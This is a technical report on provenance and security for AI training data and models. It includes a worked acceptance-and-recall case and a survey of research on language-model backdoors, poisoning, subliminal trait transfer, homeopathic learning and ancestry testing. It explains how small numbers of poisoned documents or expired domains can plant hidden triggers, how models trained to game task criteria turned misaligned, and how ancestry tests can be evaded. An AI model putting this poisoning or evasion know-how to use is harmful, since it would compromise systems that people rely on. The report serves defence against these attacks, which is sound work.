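Google helped found the Coalition for Secure AI, which announced in September 2025 that it had received Google's SAIF data, including the risk map, and would keep it up to date (Coalition for Secure AI, 2025). Organisations that use the map should therefore check the coalition's version as well as Google's.

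The coalition had published its supply-chain paper that June. It divides the supply chain into data, models, applications and infrastructure, and criticises SAIF, MITRE ATLAS and a Microsoft framework for paying too little attention to provenance, integrity checks and pretrained models from untrusted sources. The criticism is unfair to SAIF, because the 2024 paper covers all three at length, but it applies better to the risk map.

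The Coalition for Secure AI recommends blocking the deployment of any model that lacks proper provenance documentation. This is stricter than Google's earlier guidance, which described gradual progress. The coalition doesn't define "proper", so each company has to decide what documentation it will accept. Few models on Hugging Face name their training data, so a company that required a full record would have to reject nearly all of them.

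The coalition also extends the records beyond training. Many applications search a company's documents and add the relevant passages to the user's question before the model answers. An attacker who alters the search index can change those answers without touching the model, so the coalition wants documentation of the search components, filters and tools. In the same paper, the coalition recommends automatic licence checks for an application's software libraries and verifying the sources of training data to avoid unauthorised material.

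One of its proposals does not depend on the publisher's honesty. During development, an organisation records which functions of the machine-learning framework a model normally calls, and later looks for departures from that pattern. This would expose a text classifier that suddenly opened a network connection, but not a backdoor that only changed "urgent" to "not urgent", because the model would make the same calls either way.

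The coalition followed up in September 2025 with recommendations on signing models. Datasets are further behind. In October 2025, *Same same but also different* (Chuvakin, 2025) still described data provenance as complex because of the same two issues as in 2024: how much detail to record and how to check a dataset's integrity.

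## Worked example of accepting a dataset and a model

How much detail a record needs depends on the decisions people will use it to make. The case below follows one purchase through those decisions. The companies, numbers and digests are all invented.

The complaints company has grown, and it wants a better model for sorting complaints by urgency. It plans to fine-tune Tern-8B, an open-weight language model developed by Fennick Labs. For training data, it is buying Redress 3.1 from Corvane Data. Redress holds 2 million labelled complaints, which Corvane merged from four sources.

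### The two attestations

Corvane's attestation lists the sources like this:

| Source | Collected in 2025 | Records collected | Records kept | Declared licence | Concluded licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Complaints published by a bank regulator | 4 August | 1,010,000 | 940,000 | CC-BY-4.0 | CC-BY-4.0 |
| B. Complaints held by a phone ombudsman | 1 September | 640,000 | 610,000 | Contract with Corvane | Contract with Corvane |
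| C. Posts from a consumer forum | 22 September | 310,000 | 270,000 | CC-BY-4.0 | CC-BY-4.0 |
| D. Complaints on small advice websites, found through a public list of links called Advicelinks | 27–29 October | 215,000 | 180,000 | CC0-1.0 | CC-BY-4.0 |
| Total | | 2,175,000 | 2,000,000 | | |

The two licences for source D differ because Advicelinks waives its creators' rights in the list, but they had no rights in the linked pages. Corvane kept only pages that carried a CC BY notice on the day it collected them.

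The rest of the attestation covers the merged dataset. Each digest is cut to its first and last four characters.

| Field | Entry for Redress 3.1 |
|---|---|
| Name, version and digest | Redress 3.1, 40 files of 50,000 records, manifest digest 9f2c…a417 |
| Signer | Corvane Data, releases@corvane.example, 2 March 2026, with an entry in the public log |
| Sources | The four above, each with a digest of the raw file and a saved copy of the terms. Every record carries a source code and, for source D, its web address |
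| Transformations | Removed 131,000 duplicates and 44,000 records not in English. Merged, shuffled and split the rest. The attestation gives digests for the script and for the file before and after each step |
| Labellers | 24 people at one contractor, December 2025 to January 2026, with a labeller code on every record |
| Synthetic data | None |
| Custody | Six Corvane employees could edit the files throughout. The contractor could edit the labels until 30 January |
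| Known defects | Few complaints from people under 25 |
| Declared licence | Corvane's sales licence, which allows training and commercial use but not resale |
| Concluded licence | CC-BY-4.0 AND the ombudsman's contract terms |

The concluded licence in the attestation is Corvane's conclusion. The complaints company's reviewer has to write a separate conclusion in the company's records, because editing the attestation would invalidate Corvane's signature.

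Fennick both trained and published the model, so one signature covers both roles:

| Field | Entry for Tern-8B |
|---|---|
| Name, version and digest | Tern-8B 1.2: four safetensors files, configuration, tokenizer and prompt template, manifest digest 51d0…e93b |
| Signer | Fennick Labs, release@fennick.example, 20 January 2026, with an entry in the public log |
| Base model | Tern-8B-Base 1.0, digest c7a4…08f2, also by Fennick |
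| Training data | 74% web text, 15% code, 11% reference works. Fennick names the three collections but gives no digest for the web text |
| Transformations | Pretraining from June to September 2025, instruction tuning in November, conversion to safetensors on 12 January 2026 |
| Training code and platform | Code digest 03be…71dd, run on Fennick's own cluster. A script wrote the record (SLSA build level 1) |
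| Evaluations | Scores on three benchmarks, run by Fennick on the files with this digest |
| Known defects | Unreliable on complaints that mix two languages |
| Declared licence | Apache-2.0 |
| Concluded licence | Apache-2.0 for the weights and code, NOASSERTION for the training data |

CoSAI sorts signed claims into three types: integrity (the model has this digest), provenance (who made it, by what process and from what inputs) and properties such as a test score. Both tables mix the three for ease of reading, but in practice Fennick might sign the evaluations as a separate statement.

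### What each field is for

The company wants to know whether these fields would satisfy SR-4 and whether they are relevant to the attacks in AML.T0010. Published mappings provide only a partial answer.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SR-04* links the control to 22 entries in ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. Four concern supply chains, but others, such as copying stolen data to a USB drive, have little to do with provenance. None comes from ATLAS. *An investigation of security controls and MITRE ATT&CK techniques* (2022) points out that the centre's mappings don't show whether a control stops an attack completely, partly or only alongside other controls.

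*SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a MITRE framework for choosing security controls for AI systems, links SR-4 to ATLAS technique T0010 as a whole and to its AI Software, Data and Model sub-techniques. Its treatment of datasets is inconsistent. The table of threats assigns SR-4 to training data, but the list of controls marks it only for AI platforms and models, and the interview questions for SR-4 omit datasets. The question about dataset provenance appears under SR-1, the control on policy and procedures, so an assessor who prepared only the SR-4 questions would not ask Corvane's customer where the complaints came from.

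NIST's draft overlay for AI (2026) maps controls to the attack numbers in NIST's own taxonomy rather than to ATLAS.

None of these mappings covers SR-4's enhancements against ATLAS, or individual fields of a record. The table below is therefore original reasoning from the documents' wording, and nobody at MITRE, NIST or Google has endorsed it. Question numbers refer to Chaudhuri and colleagues' ten questions about a model.

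| Field | SR-4 clause | SAIF question | T0010 sub-technique | Compromise it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name and version | SR-4(2) | 4, which version is it? | Data, Model | Later replacement |
| Digest | SR-4(2), SR-4(3) | 3, has anyone changed it? | Data, Model, Container Registry | Alteration after publication, later replacement |
| Signer | SR-4(1), SR-4(3) | 1, who created it? | Data, Model | Impersonation |
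| Sources, base model and training data | SR-4(4) | 5, which data sources? | Data, Model | Upstream corruption, once somebody reports the source |
| Transformations | SR-4(4) | 6, how did they process the data? | Data, Model | Upstream corruption, if counts or digests don't add up |
| Labellers | SR-4(1) | 6 | Data | Corrupted labels, once one person is under suspicion |
| Synthetic data | SR-4(4) | 5 | Data, Model | Upstream corruption, once somebody reports the generating model |
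| Training code and platform | SR-4(1), SR-4(4) | 2 and 7, which systems and frameworks? | AI Software, Model | Upstream corruption, after news of a break-in or a bad package |
| Custody | SR-4 | None | Data, Model | Upstream corruption by an insider |
| Evaluations | SR-4(3) | 8, which evaluations? | Model | A crude replacement or alteration |
| Known defects | SR-4 | 9, are the datasets appropriate? | Data | Upstream corruption, if the supplier reports it |
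| Declared and concluded licences | SR-4, only if the company lists licence records | 10, do they need special approval? | None | A careless impersonator |

Only the name, digest, signer and evaluation fields are likely to reveal anything on the day of purchase. Most of the other fields are useful later, when a warning gives the company something to look up. Because the publisher writes every field, none of them exposes a malicious publisher.

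### The acceptance policy

The company applies its rules in order and stops at the first one that fits:

| Rule | Condition | Outcome | What lifts a hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A file doesn't match its published digest, or the release has a file missing or added | Reject | |
| 2 | A signature fails, or a signature presented as the publisher's comes from an identity the company doesn't recognise | Reject | |
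| 3 | A file is in a format that can run code when loaded, such as pickle | Reject | |
| 4 | The supplier of a dataset refuses to name a source | Reject | |
| 5 | Neither the publisher nor the trainer has signed | Hold | The publisher signs, or confirms the digest through a separate channel. For testing only, the company's own import record will do |
| 6 | The concluded licence for any part forbids the planned use, or the reviewer can't reach a conclusion | Hold | The supplier removes that part or obtains permission |
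| 7 | A required field is empty or says "unknown" | Hold | The supplier fills it in, or the security team accepts the gap in writing |
| 8 | The company hasn't finished its scans and trial | Hold | The artefact passes |
| 9 | None of the above | Admit | |

A hold that lasts 30 days becomes a rejection. All grounds for rejection are checked before any grounds for a hold, so nobody spends a week chasing a licence for a file that the company should have deleted.

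The policy borrows the distinction between mandatory and compensating controls from *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), which turns ATLAS mitigations into rules that software can run. In that framework, all mandatory controls must be in place, but any one of a set of compensating controls is enough. In this policy, nothing can substitute for passing rules 1 to 4, but each hold lists evidence that the company would accept instead.

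Rule 3 concerns the file itself, not anything the publisher signed. CoSAI uses a ban on pickle files as its example of a condition a buyer can add to what the attestation covers.

The company requires less of a base model than of a dataset it pays for. It can insist on more from Corvane because Corvane wants to be paid. The reviewer has to note gaps in the record of a base model's training data, but those gaps don't trigger rules 6 or 7. Otherwise, Fennick's missing digest for its web text would prevent the company from accepting Tern-8B.

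Both artefacts reach rule 8. For this stage, Kressel and colleagues have assessors ask how the organisation ensures that nobody poisoned the data before it arrived, but their sample answer leaves the method blank. The company scans the files, and two employees relabel 1,000 complaints to compare their labels with the contractor's. The company then fine-tunes a trial model in separate storage and tests it on letters that its own staff have labelled. On 16 March 2026 it admits both artefacts. The approval lists the two manifest digests, so a new version of either artefact must start again at rule 1.

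### Four ways the purchase could have gone differently

Suppose that file 17 of Redress doesn't match its digest. Under Rule 1, the company rejects the release, deletes its copy and downloads another. If the second copy matches, the first was probably damaged during the download. If the second copy has the same wrong digest as the first, the server is supplying a different file from the one Corvane signed, and the company should telephone Corvane before doing anything else. The other 39 files still match what Corvane signed, so the company could defensibly train on their 1,950,000 records, but it would have to treat them as a new dataset with its own digest and record.

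If the reviewer instead opens the saved copy of the forum's terms and finds CC BY-NC 4.0, where Corvane wrote CC BY 4.0, the digests and signature are still valid, and the dataset reaches rule 6, which puts it on hold. Because every record has a code identifying its source, Corvane can remove the 270,000 forum posts and sign a new release of 1,730,000 records. Alternatively, it can get permission for commercial use from the posts' rights holders. The reviewer should also reread the terms for the other three sources, since Corvane has already recorded one licence incorrectly.

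Next, suppose that the hub has signed Tern-8B but Fennick hasn't. The signature is valid and does come from the hub, so rule 2 doesn't apply, but it shows only that an account called "fennick-labs" uploaded the model. CoSAI suggests that hubs check publishers' signatures and refuse uploads with files that the manifest doesn't list. These checks would help here only if Fennick had signed something.

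Under rule 5, the company therefore puts the model on hold. It finds a contact address on Fennick's website, not on the hub, and asks for the manifest digest. If the digest in the reply matches, the company saves the email with the record and moves on to rule 6. An email is weaker than a signature because other people can't verify it later, but an attacker would have to control both the hub account and Fennick's email to fake the match. If Fennick never replies, the company uses a different model.

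The last problem is that Corvane won't name source D, which it describes only as "a commercial partner". It may have an innocent reason, such as fear that customers will buy directly from the partner for less. The company offers to sign a confidentiality agreement and show the name only to its security team and lawyer. If Corvane still refuses, the company rejects the dataset under rule 4. Corvane might promise to watch for warnings about the source, but the company would then depend on the party with the most to lose from reporting a problem. The company could reasonably buy only the 1,820,000 records that don't come from source D.

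### When there is no attestation

Most free downloads come with no attestation at all. The company's testers want a set of 12,000 labelled complaint letters, which an unknown account uploaded to a hub without a signature. Rule 5 puts the letters on hold, and the uploader doesn't answer messages. The company can still write a record of its own at the moment of import:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reference | IMP-0212 |
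| Digest | e60b…4c19, which the company computed on arrival |
| Address | The hub's address for the dataset and the exact repository version |
| Time and method | 11 March 2026, 10:42 UTC, through the company's import service |
| Saved copies | The dataset's page, its licence file and the account's profile |
| Uploader's claims | "Letters from my consultancy, 2019–2024", CC BY 4.0. Unconfirmed |
| Unknown | Who wrote the letters, who labelled them, and who held them before the upload |
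| Checks | The malware scan found nothing. Two reviewers read 200 letters and disagreed with 9 labels |
| Permitted use | Testing only |
| Signer | The company's import service |

This record covers everything from 10:42 on 11 March onwards. It shows which file the company received, from which address, and whether anyone has changed it since. If the company gives the same reference to every copy and derivative, it can also find everything that used the letters.

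The record isn't evidence of anything that happened before the company computed the digest. If an attacker had altered the file in a cache, the company would have computed and signed the digest of the altered file. Downloading the letters again from a different network and comparing digests would detect a substitution aimed only at this company, but not one that reached everybody. Signing the record also doesn't make the uploader's claims more reliable, but a colleague who finds it two years later may assume it does, so the record labels those claims "unconfirmed" and limits the letters to testing. A corrupted test set could make a bad model look good, but it couldn't put a backdoor into a model.

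The company makes an import record for signed artefacts too, because Corvane's attestation covers Redress only up to its release and the company needs its own record of what it did with the dataset afterwards. CoSAI similarly says that companies that fine-tune a model become producers themselves, and can carry the facts they have verified into the attestation for the new model.

### A recall six months later

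On 9 September 2026, the maintainers of Advicelinks publish a warning that somebody bought the lapsed domain of one of the advice websites on 6 October 2025 and filled it with made-up complaints. MITRE lists this use of expired domains under Acquire Infrastructure (T0008.002) and rates it Demonstrated. The complaints were all mild and all contained the same odd phrase. Corvane's labellers correctly marked them "not urgent", so a model trained on them could learn to treat the phrase as a sign that a complaint can wait.

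The company's checks could not have caught this. Corvane collected the pages three weeks after the domain changed hands, so its digests match the doctored text. The labels were right, so the employees who relabelled a sample would have agreed with them. Kressel and colleagues list this as a remaining risk of getting data from outside, since a trusted source may have been compromised without knowing it.

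The company hears about the warning a day later from Corvane, because the purchase contract requires notice of any compromise. (Kressel and colleagues include a question about such agreements, under control SR-8.) By now the company has eleven models. It runs a search through its lineage records:

1. Look up the domain in the records of every dataset. It appears only in Redress, where 1,240 records carry its web address.
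2. Find every dataset made from Redress. There are two, a set of bank complaints containing only source A and a random sample of 200,000 records. The bank set has none of the bad records, and the sample has 131.
3. Find every model trained on an affected dataset.
4. Find everything made from those models, including copies, further fine-tuned versions and any data they labelled.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each new find until nothing new turns up.

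The search puts five models on the recall list:

| Model | Made from | On the list? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Urgency sorter, first version | The company's own letters | No |
| 2. Urgency sorter, second version | Tern-8B and all of Redress | Yes, 1,240 bad records |
| 3. Compact urgency sorter | Quantised copy of model 2 | Yes |
| 4. Bank sorter | Tern-8B and the bank complaints from Redress | No |
| 5. Phone sorter | Model 2, fine-tuned on a phone company's letters | Yes |
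| 6. Reply drafter | Tern-8B and the company's own letters | No |
| 7. Language detector | A public dataset from 2024 | No |
| 8. Escalation predictor | Tern-8B and 60,000 new letters that model 2 had labelled | Yes, through the labels |
| 9. Live-chat sorter | Tern-8B and the random sample from Redress | Yes, 131 bad records |
| 10. Topic tagger | The company's own letters | No |
| 11. Spam filter | The company's own letters | No |

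A model on the list could have inherited the backdoor, but it may not have. The records also let staff read the 1,240 complaints and find the phrase. Staff then add the phrase to urgent complaints and check whether each model changes its answer. Models 2, 3, 5 and 9 do, but model 8 doesn't. None of model 8's 60,000 letters contains the phrase either, so it is probably clean. The company retrains it anyway, because model 2's labels are no longer reliable. Staff also search six months of incoming complaints for the phrase to find out whether anybody used it.

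Meanwhile, model 1 goes back into service. The company removes the 1,240 records, signs the remaining 1,998,760 as a new dataset and retrains model 2 on it. It then quantises the new model 2 to replace model 3, retrains model 5 from it and uses it to relabel the letters for model 8. Model 9 needs only a clean sample. In total, the work takes four training runs and one conversion.

A company with eleven models can keep these links in a spreadsheet, but one with thousands needs software. Maruseac (2025) described a way to find every model trained on a poisoned dataset by loading signatures, model cards, SLSA provenance and AI BOMs into GUAC. Maruseac presented this as groundwork, and OpenSSF likewise lists connecting model signing to GUAC among its future plans.

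Without lineage records, the company would have an invoice for Redress and its engineers' memories. Somebody would certainly remember model 2. Model 9 might be remembered if the person who drew the sample still worked there. Model 8 would be easy to miss, because its training data was the company's own letters and nobody would think of the labels as coming from Corvane. Old storage logs might fill some gaps, if the company had kept them for six months.

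The safe course would then be to suspend all eleven models and retrain every one that nobody could rule out, including the bank sorter, which was not trained on any bad records. This assumes the company knew it had a problem. If Corvane had not named source D, a warning about Advicelinks would have seemed irrelevant to the company.

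## What a valid attestation can miss

Corvane's signed account of Redress was true, but the dataset contained 1,240 complaints that an attacker had made up. A dishonest supplier could have signed an invented list of sources, and it would have passed the same checks.

If a statement is true but the artefact it describes is harmful, somebody has to examine the data or model itself. If the statement is false, the buyer needs evidence that doesn't come from the publisher.

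### How few documents an attacker needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the success of a poisoning attack depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the training data. Researchers used to measure poisoning as a percentage, which suggested that large models were fairly safe, because even 0.1% of their data is more text than most attackers could plant.

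The researchers trained language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, using about 20 tokens per weight. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random gibberish, so that a model with the backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

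The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The team taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they included a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

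It is easy to teach a model to produce gibberish, and a subtler backdoor might take more documents. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a related backdoor that made the model switch to German. The study didn't test whether backdoors survive the instruction and safety training that developers do before release. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) has since reported a backdoor that survived this training in models of 1.7 and 4 billion weights.

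At this scale, a provenance record that gives only broad proportions is not much help. Fennick's "74% web text" could be exactly right even if that text includes the 250 documents. The EU's summary of training content would probably also omit a website that supplied them.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Harmful training data can pass content screening because no single record looks wrong, whereas a reviewer who came across a page of gibberish would probably notice it.

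The best-known example is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up traits from synthetic data generated by another copy of itself. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues told a language model that it loved owls, had it write lists of numbers, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on those lists. The copy then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, according to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026). Cloud's team also passed on general bad behaviour in the same way.

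Gisler and colleagues tested this with ordinary prose. They told a model to love a particular animal and had it repeatedly paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes work. An automated judge removed paraphrases that changed the meaning. They then fine-tuned a copy of the model on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases and compared it with a copy trained on paraphrases from a model with no such instruction. Preference for the chosen animal rose by 19 points for dolphins, 11 for eagles, and two or three for elephants and wolves, but did not change reliably for owls. Preference for dolphins still rose by 18 points when the sentences were insults about dolphins.

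How much this matters in practice is disputed. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the effect to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. In its experiments, the effect rose and then fell as the add-on grew, and it vanished when all the weights were updated. The effect also depended on the standing instructions given to the model. One model mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50% under the instructions used in training, but in only 13% to 20% under two other sets. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that the effect was typically absent when all the weights were updated and often strong with LoRA.

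That should reassure a laboratory that updates every weight, but it is less reassuring for a business like the complaints company, which would probably use low-rank adaptation to save money.

Most of the evidence comes from pairs of models copied from the same original, and results across different models are mixed. This makes the synthetic-data field in a provenance record useful. If it names the model that wrote the records, a buyer can avoid fine-tuning a close relative of that model on them. The buyer can also test the generating model directly, which Gisler and colleagues suggest may still work when reading the data fails. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points to early methods for finding the trait-carrying records in an otherwise harmless dataset.

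### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

The complaints company fine-tuned a trial model on Redress before admitting it. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows how a trial like that can miss a backdoor.

Researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German, even when the user was called Michael. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. A copy trained on only the 5,000 lists for the same number of steps still never answered in German.

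Their explanation is that the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the name Michael always occur together in the poisoned lists, so training could link German to either. From these lists alone, it mostly links German to the task, which doesn't come up in ordinary conversation. The clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the more likely cause.

They express this as a simple regression model. The share of the trait that appears when a user mentions the trigger is

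L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

where p is the number of poisoned examples and n the number of clean ones. The value of q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values (a = 50 and c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples give about 3% on their own. With 100,000 closely matching clean examples, they give about 76%. The formula doesn't cover everything, since a large enough number of poisoned examples sometimes worked without any clean data.

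The effect also appeared in an image classifier. In another test, the researchers trained a model only on examples of a model gaming the criteria for its tasks, each with an instruction inviting it to do so. Under that instruction, the trained model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of questions. When the examples made up only a fifth of the training set, the figure was 15.7%. The language experiments used two small models, nearly always with low-rank adaptation, so nobody knows how common the effect is in larger ones.

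Corvane could therefore truthfully certify that a model trained on Redress behaves well. The company could confirm this in a trial and still get a backdoor when it added its own letters to the training data. It should run the trial on the exact mixture it plans to use, and repeat it when the mixture changes.

Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing or standardising anything that marks where a record came from, such as a template or tag, though they haven't tested this. Every record in Redress has a source code and a labeller code. The company needs both for recalls, but it should keep them in a separate column that is never given to the model.

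### How source records help inspection

Provenance can't make poison visible, but it can reduce the amount of data that somebody has to read.

Suppose 250 documents in a dataset of 10 million are poisoned. A reviewer who reads 10,000 at random sees one in every thousand, so each poisoned document has a 99.9% chance of being missed. The chance of missing all 250 is 0.999 to the power of 250, or about 78%.

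Suppose the records show that all 250 poisoned documents came from one source, which supplied 50,000 documents. If a reviewer reads 1,000 of those, or one in fifty, the chance of missing every poisoned document falls to 0.98 to the power of 250, which is under 1%.

| What the reviewer searches | Documents read | Chance of finding at least one poisoned document |
|---|---|---|
| The whole dataset | 10,000 | 22% |
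| The whole dataset | 183,000 | 99% |
| The suspect source | 1,000 | 99% |
| The suspect source, if the reviewer recognises only one poisoned document in ten | 1,000 | 39% |

At one minute per document, one person would need about a year and a half of working days to read 183,000 documents and about two days to read 1,000.

The 99% figure for the suspect source assumes that the reviewer can recognise the poison and already suspects the right source. Nobody would recognise the number lists as poison, however many they read. Without a warning about one source, the reviewer would have to read 1,000 documents from each of 200 sources of that size, which is slower than sampling the whole dataset. An attacker could also spread the 250 poisoned documents across many sources.

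If the company gets a warning before training on the data, it may not need to read anything. It could delete the whole source and lose 0.5% of the dataset. Reading is more useful after training, when the company has to decide whether to retrain the model.

### Testing whether one model descends from another

All of this depends on an accurate list of sources. A publisher may have a reason to lie. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) gives the example of a start-up that fine-tunes another company's model and, to get round the licence, claims to have trained its own from scratch. Publishers also make mistakes, as the audits of licence labels showed, and many don't state their sources. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) points out that Hugging Face doesn't verify the tag that names a model's parent.

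Researchers have developed several ways to check a model's ancestry without relying on the publisher's account. If the weights of a model and its suspected parent are both available, a tester can compare them directly. Each layer of a neural network contains thousands of units in an arbitrary order. Two models trained separately would have similar units in the same positions only by chance, but a fine-tuned model usually keeps its parent's order. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that pairs up the most similar units in two models and checks whether their positions agree. Someone could defeat this test by shuffling the units, so the paper also includes a version that allows for shuffling, though it gives less exact statistics.

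Bin Adil and Aamir compare small samples of the weights, which takes about two minutes on a laptop. Their tool can also estimate the proportion of each source model in a merged model. For one merge of three models with published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, it estimated 0.37, 0.35 and 0.29.

If a model is available only as an online service, the tester has to query it. Nikolić and colleagues give a suspect model and its possible original the same random prompts and count how often their next tokens (roughly, words) agree. They conclude that the two are related only if this rate is significantly higher than the suspect's rate of agreement with unrelated models. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, use 40 multiple-choice questions that the original model reliably gets wrong in an unusual way, and check whether the suspect makes the same mistakes. *One Token Is Enough* (2026)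 describes an even simpler test, which repeatedly asks for things such as a random number between 1 and 100 and compares the distributions of answers. The paper reports one service, sold under a proprietary brand, whose answers matched those of an open-weight Qwen model.

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, rely on the tendency of models to memorise data from late in training slightly better than data from early in training. If a suspect model predicts the later parts of a publisher's training data better than the earlier parts, it probably descends from the publisher's model. Trainers normally shuffle their data, so an unrelated model would show this pattern only by chance, and the tester can calculate that chance exactly.

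| Test | Access it needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | All the weights of both models | Identified all 69 related pairs among 210 |
| Bin Adil and Aamir | 100 to 300 megabytes of weights for a model with 7 billion | Picked the right parent for 13 of 13 models, with no false matches in 107 unrelated pairs |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | The order of the original's training data, and answers from the suspect | Odds of a chance result of about 1 in 100 million or less for all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models |
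| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers from both models and from unrelated ones | Found 80–90% of derived models, and 90–95% of its matches were right |
| Zhang and colleagues | Word probabilities from the original, text answers from the suspect | Found 87.8% of related pairs with a 1% false-positive rate |
| *One Token Is Enough* | About a hundred one-word answers | Under 11% errors of each kind when checking a model's identity |

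These figures depend heavily on the test conditions. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, the Nikolić test found only 19.4% of related pairs at a 1% false-positive rate, mainly because the original models received plain text while many suspect models received prompts in a chat format. When every model received plain text, the Nikolić test ranked pairs slightly better overall than Stemma, though Stemma still did better at very low false-positive rates.

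Even a 1% false-positive rate is high for a broad search. A company that compared one model with 37 possible parents would have about a 31% chance of at least one false match, if the errors were independent. Zhang and colleagues warn against basing an accusation on their test alone. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between weight patterns in Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, compared with roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied that its model came from Alibaba's. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, no neutral party could repeat the analysis.

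A clear match is good evidence against a claim to have trained a model from scratch, but the lack of a match doesn't prove independence. Distillation, training one model on another's outputs, leaves no link between their weights, so the weight tests classify a distilled model as unrelated. Neither of the two main question-based tests has been tried against someone who knew about it and was trying to evade it.

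The complaints company has the weights of Tern-8B. If Fennick also publishes the weights of its base model, the company could check the claimed ancestry in a few minutes, and compare Tern-8B with any model known to have a backdoor. These checks take little effort, so the company could add them to its acceptance policy and put a model on hold, rather than reject it, if they find a mismatch.

### Testing whether a model trained on given data

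A claim about training data is much harder to check. Membership inference tries to tell whether a particular record was in the training set, usually by measuring how well the model predicts it. The strongest versions train many other models for comparison, some with the record and some without. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, scaled up one of these to models with as many as a billion weights. In practical settings it scored below 0.7, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1, so a buyer could not rely on it to check an attestation.

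Dataset inference combines the weak signals from many records. The tester compares how well the model predicts the disputed dataset with how well it predicts similar text that it can't have been trained on. The comparison text has to be very similar. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) found that small differences in topic or wording produced many false positives, even between different posts from the same blogs. A dishonest claimant could choose mismatched text to make an innocent developer look guilty.

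The paper's solution is to have a language model write the comparison text. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tested this method on samples of 2,000 records, and it was right in 12 of 32 cases, fewer than the 16 expected from random guessing. The method had mainly detected the difference between real and synthetic text. That difference largely disappeared for at least one dataset when the researchers used far more data to generate the comparison text, so the method may suit large collections better than small ones.

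The test by Kuditipudi and colleagues is more reliable, but only for a publisher who kept the exact training order. It also found what appears to be an honest mistake. According to its documentation, pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model that researchers often use to study training, was trained on a deduplicated text collection. The test indicated that it was trained on the version with duplicates, a result with a probability of about 1 in 10⁶⁰ of occurring by chance. The publisher's signature on that documentation would have been valid despite the apparent error.

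### Proofs of training data

The trainer could instead supply the evidence. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes an early scheme called proof-of-learning. The trainer hands over encrypted checkpoints and a list of the data used between each checkpoint and the next. A verifier repeats the training between two checkpoints and checks whether the resulting weights are close enough to the trainer's. Checking a few intervals takes a fraction of the original compute, but checking them all means repeating the whole training run.

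Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, coined the term "Proof-of-Training-Data" for any procedure that lets a trainer convince a verifier of what data a model was trained on. In the first of their two methods, the trainer commits in advance to the random number that determines such things as the order of the data, which makes it harder to invent a convincing training history afterwards. The second relies on the tendency of models to fit recent examples unusually well for a short time. A saved checkpoint should therefore fit the records that the trainer claims to have used just before it especially well. Their procedure caught a wide variety of attempts to cheat, including every known attack on proof-of-learning.

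Later work has pursued the same goal in different ways. Kuditipudi and colleagues use a similar memory effect but need only the finished model, while hardware-backed attestation relies on a processor to record the inputs. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) observed that developers mostly ignored such tools and made general claims in model cards that nobody could verify.

### The costs of asking for more

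Developers can object that detailed records reveal trade secrets. Kuditipudi and colleagues acknowledge that competition and copyright claims may make developers unwilling to disclose their training data. They suggest disclosing only part of it, such as the order in which the model was trained on Wikipedia articles. That would be enough to test whether one model descends from another, but a buyer couldn't use it to check whether the model had been trained on data from a poisoned forum.

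A trainer could show its full list of sources to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement. It could also publish the root of a hash tree built from the list and later prove that a particular source was included. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes checking a model's descent through a trusted third party or with a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes a fact without revealing the data behind it. Both proposals are still theoretical for models of this size.

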